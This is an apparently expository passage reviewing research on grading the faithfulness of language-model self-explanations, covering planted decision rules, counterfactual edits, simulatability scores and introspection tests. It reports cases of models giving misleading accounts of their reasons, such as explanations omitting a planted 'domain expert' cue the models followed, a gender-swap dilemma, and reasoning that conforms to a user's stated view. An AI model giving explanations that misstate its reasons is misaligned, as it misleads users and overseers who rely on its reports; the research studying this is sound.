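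Some edits may fail unnoticed. Xie, Cao and colleagues found in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that edited models can score almost perfectly on the usual tests and still tend to produce the original fact. Even a successful edit shows only that the model has the new fact available. A model given the new fact that Rihanna is a researcher might answer no for another reason, such as a general tendency to answer no.

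### Planting a whole decision rule

Chan and colleagues suggested that future tests could use a simple model such as linear regression, whose formula is the correct explanation. Similarly, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained large language models to make choices according to a formula. Their experiment provides known reasons against which to grade a self-explanation, though they didn't set out to test faithfulness metrics.

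They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

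Each *w* is the weight of an attribute, and each *x* is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. Suppose floor area has a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60. On the common scale, condo A is 0.3 higher than condo B in floor area and 0.5 higher in ceiling height, and the condos are otherwise equal. Condo A's score minus condo B's is 80 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.5 = −6, so Macbeth chooses condo B.

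The experiment had four steps:

1. Train GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples never stated the weights.
2. Give the models 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and use logistic regression to estimate the weights behind their answers.
3. In separate sessions, ask the models how heavily they weigh each attribute.
4. Compare the stated weights with the estimated ones.

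The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. The weights the models stated correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. The models couldn't have guessed these weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models, which had not seen the choices, to state their weights for the same decisions. These answers had almost no correlation with the trained models' weights.

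The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves by giving them the correct weights for 50 decision-makers, and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the groups swapped and averaged the results. To see whether the improvement generalized, they also asked about 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had never seen these characters' choices, so they had to rely on their existing ideas about what the characters would prefer.

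| Correlation between stated and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models' statements, compared with the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, before explanation training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after explanation training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before explanation training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after explanation training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

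These correlations may understate the models' accuracy because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. If GPT-4o had learned the planted weights perfectly, and the first correlation was only 0.84 because of estimation error, then even perfect statements would have scored about 0.84. A correlation can also hide some errors, since a model that stated every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

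Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to state matching weights without inspecting their own processes.

### Why planted weights are a stronger ground truth than ablation

The researchers planted the weights, so they know the intended rule before they test the model and can check whether their measurements recover it. A grader who deletes the income from an ordinary loan application can't do this. The model also chooses between ordinary pairs of condos, with no blank lines or masked words to confuse it.

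Another advantage is that the rule is additive, so an attribute's effect on the score doesn't depend on the others. Removing floor area from the full description changes the score by the same amount as adding it to an empty one. This largely removes the conflicts between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

The experiment also supports learning a model's reasons by varying its inputs. Logistic regression compares choices across many combinations of attributes, and it recovered weights close to the planted ones, even though errors in both training and estimation lowered the correlation. Input variation can therefore identify what drives a model's choices when the relevant features are known and vary enough, and their effects are additive.

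### Where ordinary decisions differ

The test with new decision-makers lacks some of these advantages. Nobody planted the preferences, so the models' answers can only be checked against the weights that the regression estimated. Common sense could also help the models state the preferences, since they may expect Jean Valjean to prefer a cheap cereal. The improvement from about 0.4 to 0.7 is real, but some of it may come from learning to use the scale from −100 to 100 consistently.

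The regression also assumes an additive rule, which an ordinary decision may not follow. For example, a model might require either one of an applicant's two recommendations (OR) or both (AND). If the four combinations are equally common, fitting an additive formula by least squares gives each recommendation a weight of one half under both rules. The statements "either one was enough" and "I needed both" would therefore get the same grade, though each is true of only one rule.

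Another reason free explanations are harder to grade is that the model has to identify the relevant features itself, and it might omit one that the grader never thought to test. Plunkett and colleagues listed five attributes and asked the models for a number for each. A model that can do this may still leave out an applicant's gender when it explains a hiring decision in its own words.

A grader could make the planted test more realistic by training one model on OR decisions and another on AND decisions. After checking that each model follows its rule on new cases, the grader would run the full procedure, including the control edits and the tests of pairs. If the procedure can't distinguish the two models, it shouldn't be trusted on decisions whose rules are unknown.

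Even this would only validate claims about how inputs affect outputs. A model trained on the decisions of Alice's bank might learn to check gender first or credit first, and the grader can't determine which from the training data.

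## Grading the predictions an explanation supports

Most models have no planted rule to check an explanation against, so a grader can instead judge an explanation by the predictions it supports. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan cites the applicant's income, a reader should be able to predict the model's decision for a higher income. The grader can then run the model on the application with that higher income to check the prediction.

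### When the model names the edit itself

Some explanations include an explicit prediction. Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as having a high risk of heart disease and generates the explanation, "If his blood pressure were 110, I would have said low risk." The grader changes 135 to 110 and runs the model in a new session. Researchers call this kind of explanation a self-generated counterfactual, and they call it valid if the answer changes as stated.

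Edited inputs are the right test here because the model generated the edit, so the grader doesn't have to guess which feature to change or what to replace it with. The explanation also contains no claims about the model's inner workings.

Madsen and colleagues, whose résumé example works this way, found that the pass rate depended on the model, the task and the format of the explanation. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral 7B, and redactions for Falcon 40B. In a redaction, the model blacks out the words it needed, and the explanation passes if the model can't answer from what is left. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could always pass by blacking out the whole text. They didn't see this happen, but a reader couldn't detect it from the pass rate alone.

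### Valid edits that are far too large

A counterfactual can also pass while revealing little about the model, by changing so much that almost any model would change its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this with three datasets small enough to test every possible input. One contains all 1,600 combinations of a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model has to say whether the house costs more than $1.5 million. After running a model on all 1,600 houses, the researchers knew the smallest edit that would reverse each answer.

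They measured edits with Gower's distance, which takes the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. Their score for a valid edit is:

excess distance = distance to the proposed input − distance to the nearest input that reverses the answer

Suppose a house has 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet, and the smallest edit that reverses the answer is to raise the area to 4,500. Areas range from 500 to 10,000, so the distance is (1,500/9,500)/4 ≈ 0.04. The model instead outputs the largest house in the dataset, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet. The distance for this edit is (2/4 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 7,000/9,500)/4 ≈ 0.64. The edit is valid, but its excess distance is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60.

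When OpenAI's o3 had to push a price above the threshold, it proposed that largest house in 46% of cases. Its results on the three datasets were:

| o3's proposed edits | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request: valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain request: excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Plain request: found a smallest valid edit | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Asked for the smallest edit: excess distance if valid | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
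| Asked for the smallest edit: found one | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little. Only about 40% of o3's edits were valid. On the income dataset, average validity across all seven models fell from 97% to 36%.

The perfect scores in the first row are almost no evidence that o3 knows its own behavior, because anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could have proposed the same edits. The problem shows up in excess distance, but that measure covers only valid edits, so a model could do well on it with tiny edits that seldom work. A grader therefore needs to report both numbers.

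Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple reasons for the failures. The models' answers were stable, since 91.4% of the invalid edits from Llama 3.3 70B stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. The stronger models could also calculate the distances, and o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. But in 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and often wrote as if another system were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

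### Counterfactuals in ordinary text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report a more encouraging trend. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that the models' own answers would change. With a plain prompt, the share of valid edits on the reviews ranged from 3% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 94% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. This share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

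The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but the researchers couldn't say how much smaller a valid edit might have been, because nobody can run a model on every possible film review. In their illustration, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The model's answer changes, but the test doesn't show which of these edits were needed to change it.

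As with the word-insertion scores, the trend with size may not reflect self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues note that a model can also pass by imitating people well, both when it classifies a text and when it edits one.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the important words before editing. Of the three prompts tested, this one produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. It also produced the edits that overlapped most with the evidence people had marked in 15 of 20. But compared with the plain prompt, validity rose in 11 combinations and fell in 9, so edits that look more reasonable to people are not reliably better predictions of the model's behavior.

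### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Most explanations don't name an edit, so a reader has to work out what they imply. Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Harry Mayne also led a large test of it, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne and colleagues used this procedure:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
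2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation added.
4. The model under test answers the similar question, and the grader checks both predictions.

Their score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

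If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means they removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same score. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that older tests with planted cues no longer work well because newer models have learned to ignore the cues. Every useful model changes its answer on some similar inputs, so NSG should still have something to measure.

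The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, each pair consists of two records that differ in at most two features. Taking both records from the dataset avoids implausible combinations, such as an executive on a very low salary, which the researchers got when they used Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time. The staff records are synthetic, however, and the researchers generated the seventh dataset, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

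All 18 models wrote explanations that improved predictions on average. The average NSG over five predictors ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models scored higher only up to a point, since the small Gemma model scored above GPT-5.2 (34.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%). Scores varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions much worse (−30.4%).

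Some of the remaining errors don't come from the explanations, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most common answer to each question would have scored 77.8%, while the measured score was 35.6%.

### Explanations written by other models

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. Without explanations, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 20.4%. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have a similar effect, whoever wrote it.

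Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Family explained | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than the borrowed ones in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But the borrowed explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so another capable model could supply most of what helped the predictors by working out why anyone would give that answer. A high NSG by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model has reported anything particular to itself.

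### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B among the ten models they list.

In one of the driving dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way. A reader of GPT-5.2's explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again, because the explanation does not suggest that gender matters.

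Each model answered each question only once, though, and in another dilemma GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary. A model that chooses at random between two equal outcomes will often appear to contradict itself. Repeated runs would show whether GPT-5.2 really favors the women. The overall rates probably overstate how often explanations misled the predictors, because they include some chance reversals, as well as cases that all five predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

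### Human readers

People may use explanations differently than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

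Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of only about 5%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing the question a second time may have contributed to their confidence, but people who become much more confident without becoming much more accurate are worse judges of when to rely on the model.

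Participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. Other explanations drew attention to a plausible detail that didn't decide the model's answer. One participant reasoned that because an explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

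Language models acting as judges gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions both answered, the judges' predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with model judges is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help a person.

### Rewarding explanations that allow correct predictions

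Hase and Potts turned simulatability into a training method. They plant a cue in a question and show the model's reasoning to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the answer the first model would give without the cue. Reasoning that leads to a correct prediction becomes a positive example. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say that the cue influenced it. The rewrite becomes a positive example if the simulator then predicts correctly.

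Their score for these cue tests is:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero, because it would never correctly identify an uninfluenced answer. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset of sentence pairs, detection of the cue's influence rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The improvement extended to persuasive cues absent from training.

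In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which a husband had been saving, and then adds the opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model argued that the offense was minor and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, said it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and answered no. A reader of the new reasoning can tell that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

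The gains were much smaller, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when another model wrote general variations of the questions, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The reasoning itself became more helpful on two of the four datasets. On the other two, accuracy rose because the answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. A reward for predictability can therefore make a model's answers more predictable, which may be useful in lending decisions, without making its explanations more faithful.

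Training also raised the score only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and general variations. The low rate of false alarms suggests that the models learned more than to say by default that a cue influenced them. But if they had learned to report whatever influenced them, the direction of the cue should have mattered less. They seem to have learned something narrower, perhaps to detect when they were following a suggestion.

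*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* trains a model to name the word whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer, which it finds by blacking out each word of the text in turn. For a 13-billion-parameter model classifying the sentiment of short texts, the share of named words whose removal changed the answer rose from 14.0% to 25.5%.

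The model's score was close to the best that the format allows. The training answers themselves scored only 30.4%, because often no single word can change the answer. The researchers compared only explanations with the same number of words, so longer lists had no advantage. Training on single words also improved the model's counterfactuals, which suggests that the model learned more than a format.

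Still, the model was trained on the results of deleting one word at a time, so redundant words distort its training. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative answer, the training answer is whichever word scores slightly higher, possibly an unimportant one. The model learns to confidently name a single word when the accurate explanation is that either was enough.

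### The choice of similar inputs

Simulatability depends on the questions the grader asks. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, NSG fell as the paired records became less alike, so a grader can raise the score by choosing closer neighbors. In Hong and Roth's study, the change in human accuracy ranged from a 2-point loss on variations written by GPT-3.5 to a 6-point gain when the altered question included extra facts. Hase and Potts kept variations on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator had to rely on the reasoning.

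An average over many neighbors can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a hiring model uses gender but its explanations leave it out, and gender differs in only 2% of the pairs. The omission can lower the predictor's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so otherwise helpful explanations will still score well. An auditor who cares about gender should choose pairs that differ in gender and report the score on those pairs separately.

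### What the predictor already knows

Madsen and colleagues object that a predictor can be right without using the explanation. Subtracting the accuracy it achieves without the explanation removes much of this problem, but the score still depends on the predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the three weaker predictors started at 65% to 68% accuracy, and explanations removed about a third of their errors. The two stronger ones started at 78% to 79%, and explanations removed just under a quarter, although the researchers ran these two on fewer pairs. An NSG of 0.30 therefore reflects both the explanation and the predictor. Rankings are more stable, since the five predictors largely agreed on which models wrote more helpful explanations.

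NSG also depends on what the predictor sees at the start. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest NSG of the 18 models, but the highest of the Qwen models when the baseline also hid the original answer. The model gives almost the same answer to everything, so a predictor learns a lot from seeing one answer.

Predictors can also fail because they lack knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction doesn't count against the explanation.

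### Good predictions from a false account

Mayne and colleagues say they aim to test whether an explanation accurately describes the model's true reasoning process. NSG can't establish that, because models with different processes can behave identically. Suppose Alice's bank, which checks gender first, said, "We check credit first, then refuse any women who remain." This explanation would be false, but it would earn a perfect score because it lets a reader predict every decision the bank makes.

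The true statement "We refused her because of her gender" would score worse, because a reader would probably wrongly expect the bank to lend to a man with the same bad credit. An explanation that stated both requirements could prevent this mistake, but it would get the same score whichever check it said came first.

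## Deciding whether a well-graded explanation shows introspection

A false explanation can still support correct predictions, so a good grade doesn't show how the model arrived at its explanation. Many people who ask models to explain themselves hope for introspection, which means that a model reports its internal states or processes by drawing on them directly rather than inferring them from the input or general knowledge. A weaker requirement is privileged access, which means that a model can report facts about itself better than an outside observer who sees the same inputs and outputs.

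### Three ways to name the right feature

Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant and explains, "I refused because of the income." The grader raises the income, the model approves the loan, and the explanation passes. The model could have produced that sentence in at least three ways:

- **Guessing:** income usually matters in lending, so the model names it without using anything about this decision.
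- **Self-prediction:** the model works out what it would decide if the income were higher, and finds that it would approve.
- **Consultation:** the explanation draws on the computation that produced the refusal, and that computation used the income.

Only consultation is introspection in the sense above. Each possibility needs its own control:

| Possibility | Control | Weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|
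| Guessing | Compare the model with a classifier that sees only the input, or with another model trained on the same labels | A better classifier or observer might have matched the model |
| Self-prediction | Have the model answer the edited input directly, and check whether those answers predict the labels as well as its explanations do | If they do, the model may still have consulted the original process |
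| Consultation | Change the model's internal state without changing the text, and check whether the explanation changes to match | Any disturbance might change the explanation, so the grader also needs a disturbance unrelated to the feature |

Testing more edited inputs can reveal guessing, but it can't distinguish self-prediction from consultation, because the grader's label depends only on the model's answers to the original and edited inputs.

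### Training a model to report the effect of a hint

Li and colleagues trained models on this kind of label. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The model they wanted to explain, Qwen3-8B, answered each question with and without the hint.

They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to explain these results. The copy was given the question and the hint, and had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer and what Qwen would answer without it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, on the same task. An explanation counted as an exact match only if both parts were right. The column for change or no change is an F1 score, which balances missed changes against false alarms and is 100 for a perfect explainer.

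| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Exact match | Change or no change (F1) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, so the ability to report these effects came from training.

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained models as privileged access. The gap could also arise because Qwen learns better than Llama. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a broader version of this point, that one model may predict itself better than it predicts another because the two differ in training or design. Li and colleagues therefore also reversed the roles. When the task was to explain Llama, Llama reached 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Scores for the two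 targets aren't comparable because Llama was given a different hint, about "the previous, unrelated question". But for each target, the model explaining itself scored higher than the other model, which a general difference in ability can't account for.

The experiment therefore supports privileged access relative to one particular observer. It is much weaker evidence of introspection, because the task rewards self-prediction. A trained copy of Qwen could use this procedure:

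1. Answer the question while ignoring the hint.
2. Report that answer as the one Qwen would give without the hint.
3. Predict a change if that answer differs from the hint, and no change if it matches.

This procedure uses no information about how the hint affected Qwen, yet it would do well. A random hint matches the model's own answer about a quarter of the time, and the procedure is right in those cases. In the other cases, it is right whenever Qwen follows the hint. Li and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. If exactly half the answers changed, always to the hinted option, a copy that perfectly reproduced Qwen's unhinted answers would score 25% + 50% = 75%. The score would be higher if Qwen followed the hints more often.

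The results also suggest that much of the advantage comes from knowing Qwen's unhinted answer. In 92% of the cases where the trained copy of Qwen got that answer right, it also got the change right (83.4/90.6). For Llama the figure was 81% (58.1/71.6). If Llama had known the unhinted answers as well as Qwen's copy did, and nothing else had changed, its exact-match score would have been about 74%, closing roughly 60% of the gap. Llama can often get the unhinted answer by knowing the correct one, but a copy of Qwen is also likely to repeat Qwen's mistakes.

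Another experiment in the paper suggests that the advantage comes from similarity between models. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, given the activations as input. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B's 76.2, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. If a closely related model can describe a model's features as well as the model itself, then the model's access to those features isn't private.

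### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already studied self-prediction directly in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character, without writing out any reasoning, and then ran the models on the prompt to check. As in the hint experiment, they trained one model on its own behavior and another on the same examples.

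Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Even with more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%, so it can't have been relying only on a memorized description of its earlier behavior.

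Binder and colleagues call this introspection, which they define as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from the training data. They suggest that it works by self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character of a story, which they can't compute internally before writing anything.

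Self-simulation gives a model real information about itself, but only about what it would output. In the loan example, it would show that a higher income leads to approval, which may be all the applicant needs. It wouldn't show whether the model had checked the income or the credit score first.

The advantage also disappeared in the test closest to the hint experiment. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. One possible reason is that predicting whether an answer will change doesn't require predicting the exact answer, where a copy has the clearest advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's copy was also better at predicting whether the answer would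 change in the hint task. The observers also differed, and GPT-4o is much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a model's forecast of its choice from a direct answer. They gave models ethical dilemmas and recorded what each model chose after reasoning at length, what it chose immediately, and what it predicted, without reasoning, that it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were, so its forecasts weren't simply its immediate choices.

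Their analysis suggests that another model, Qwen3-32B, may not have been examining itself either. When asked for a forecast, this model spread its attention over more of the dilemma's text. Copying that attention pattern into a run where the model answered directly reproduced 23.9% of the difference between forecasting and answering directly. The researchers suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis. If so, asking for a forecast may just produce a more careful answer, which happens to resemble the reasoned one. A grader could test this by also asking for a careful immediate answer, with no mention of prediction.

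### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to establish both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that the model cannot pass by using cues in the input. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

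They argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because a language model uses internal states for everything it does. A model that classifies a film review as positive reads that answer from its internal states, but nobody calls this introspection. Self-simulation has the same limitation. The model computes a possible answer and reads a property from it, which gives it an advantage over outsiders but doesn't require it to represent its own processing.

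To test for privileged access, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only the input. They applied them to a 2025 experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model predicted labels computed from its own activations. Each label recorded which side of a direction in the model's internal space a sentence fell on. The model learned to predict the labels from examples in its prompt, which looked like access to its own activations. But classifiers that used only the initial representation of each word, before the model had processed the words together, did as well or better.

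Other labels came from a classifier trained to detect ethical violations. For these, they shuffled the classifier's training data so that the labels no longer had any relation to ethics. The labels still recorded a fact about the model's activations, but the model now did little better than always giving the most common label. Before the shuffle, it had probably been learning which sentences described bad behavior.

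They got similar results in an experiment on conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt stated, such as when the prompt stated that the capital of France is Rome. The labels recorded how strongly the model's internal states favored each answer. A classifier that saw only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" matched or beat the model's accuracy on these labels, even though it had no information about the conflict.

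The same control would work for explanations graded by editing the input. The grader trains a classifier to predict, from an application's text, whether changing the income changes the decision, and tests it on new applications. If the classifier predicts this as well as the model's explanations do, those explanations are not evidence of privileged access. Randomly planted preferences, like Macbeth's in the condo experiment, are another control for guessing.

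The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be highly accurate, but the rule need not represent the internal state as a state of the model. They acknowledge having no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

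### The case for a functional definition

Other researchers define introspection by what a model can do, which makes it easier to test. Naphade and colleagues call a model introspective about a property of its behavior if it can compute that property directly and accurately. Self-prediction meets this definition, as they intend. Accurate self-prediction is useful to someone who wants to know in advance whether a model will violate a rule, even if the model doesn't represent its own states.

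Jack Lindsey proposes a more demanding definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A model's description of its internal state must meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state it describes.
- **Internality:** the model could not have inferred the state from its own earlier outputs.
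- **Metacognitive representation:** the description comes from an internal representation of the state itself, such as a representation of "a thought about love".

A grade based on edited inputs measures only accuracy, and only for claims about inputs and outputs. So even on Lindsey's definition, a well-graded explanation isn't necessarily introspective.

Lindsey tests grounding by injecting a pattern that represents some concept into the model's activations, then asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. The input text stays the same, so the model can't get the answer by reading it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

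Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass by detecting that something is unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activations from an odd prompt. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original kind of test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

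Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. In their test, a model must identify which of ten positions in a text received the injection, or answer that none did. Three open models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. Random disturbances of the same size brought accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the change. The researchers also found a small group of components that influenced whether the model reported a change and another that influenced which position it named.

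I would accept these as reports about internal states in Lindsey's functional sense, but they say little about explanations of ordinary decisions.

 

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that the location of an injection is unusually easy to recover. After only 8.4 billion tokens of training, a simple classifier could identify the location from the activations of OLMo 3 32B with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model's answers were 89.6% accurate. The model can evidently learn to report a signal that is easy to recover from its activations, but its reason for refusing a loan may be much harder to recover.

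The results also depend heavily on the setup. The same finished model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers injected the signal at a later layer. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether their computation had changed and found that none did better than chance. Yet a classifier detected the changes from the activations with 75.0% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model can therefore contain the information needed for a correct report and still fail to give one.

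### Looking for the cue inside the explanation

Injected thoughts are very different from what self-explanations usually describe. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) instead studied whether a model uses a planted cue again when it explains its answer. The cue was the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option.

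Across 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate of answering X by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B, from baselines near 22%. The models were then asked, "Why did you choose (X)?" Qwen3-8B attributed the answer to the cue in 6.4% of its explanations, and each of the other three models in the study did so in at most 1.8%.

We can't tell from the omissions what happened inside the model. The cue may have had no effect on the explanation, or it may have shaped the explanation without appearing in the text. A mention would be ambiguous too, because the cue is still in the prompt when the model explains itself, so another model reading the same prompt might also guess that the expert's opinion mattered.

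Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for three kinds of internal evidence and paired each with a control:

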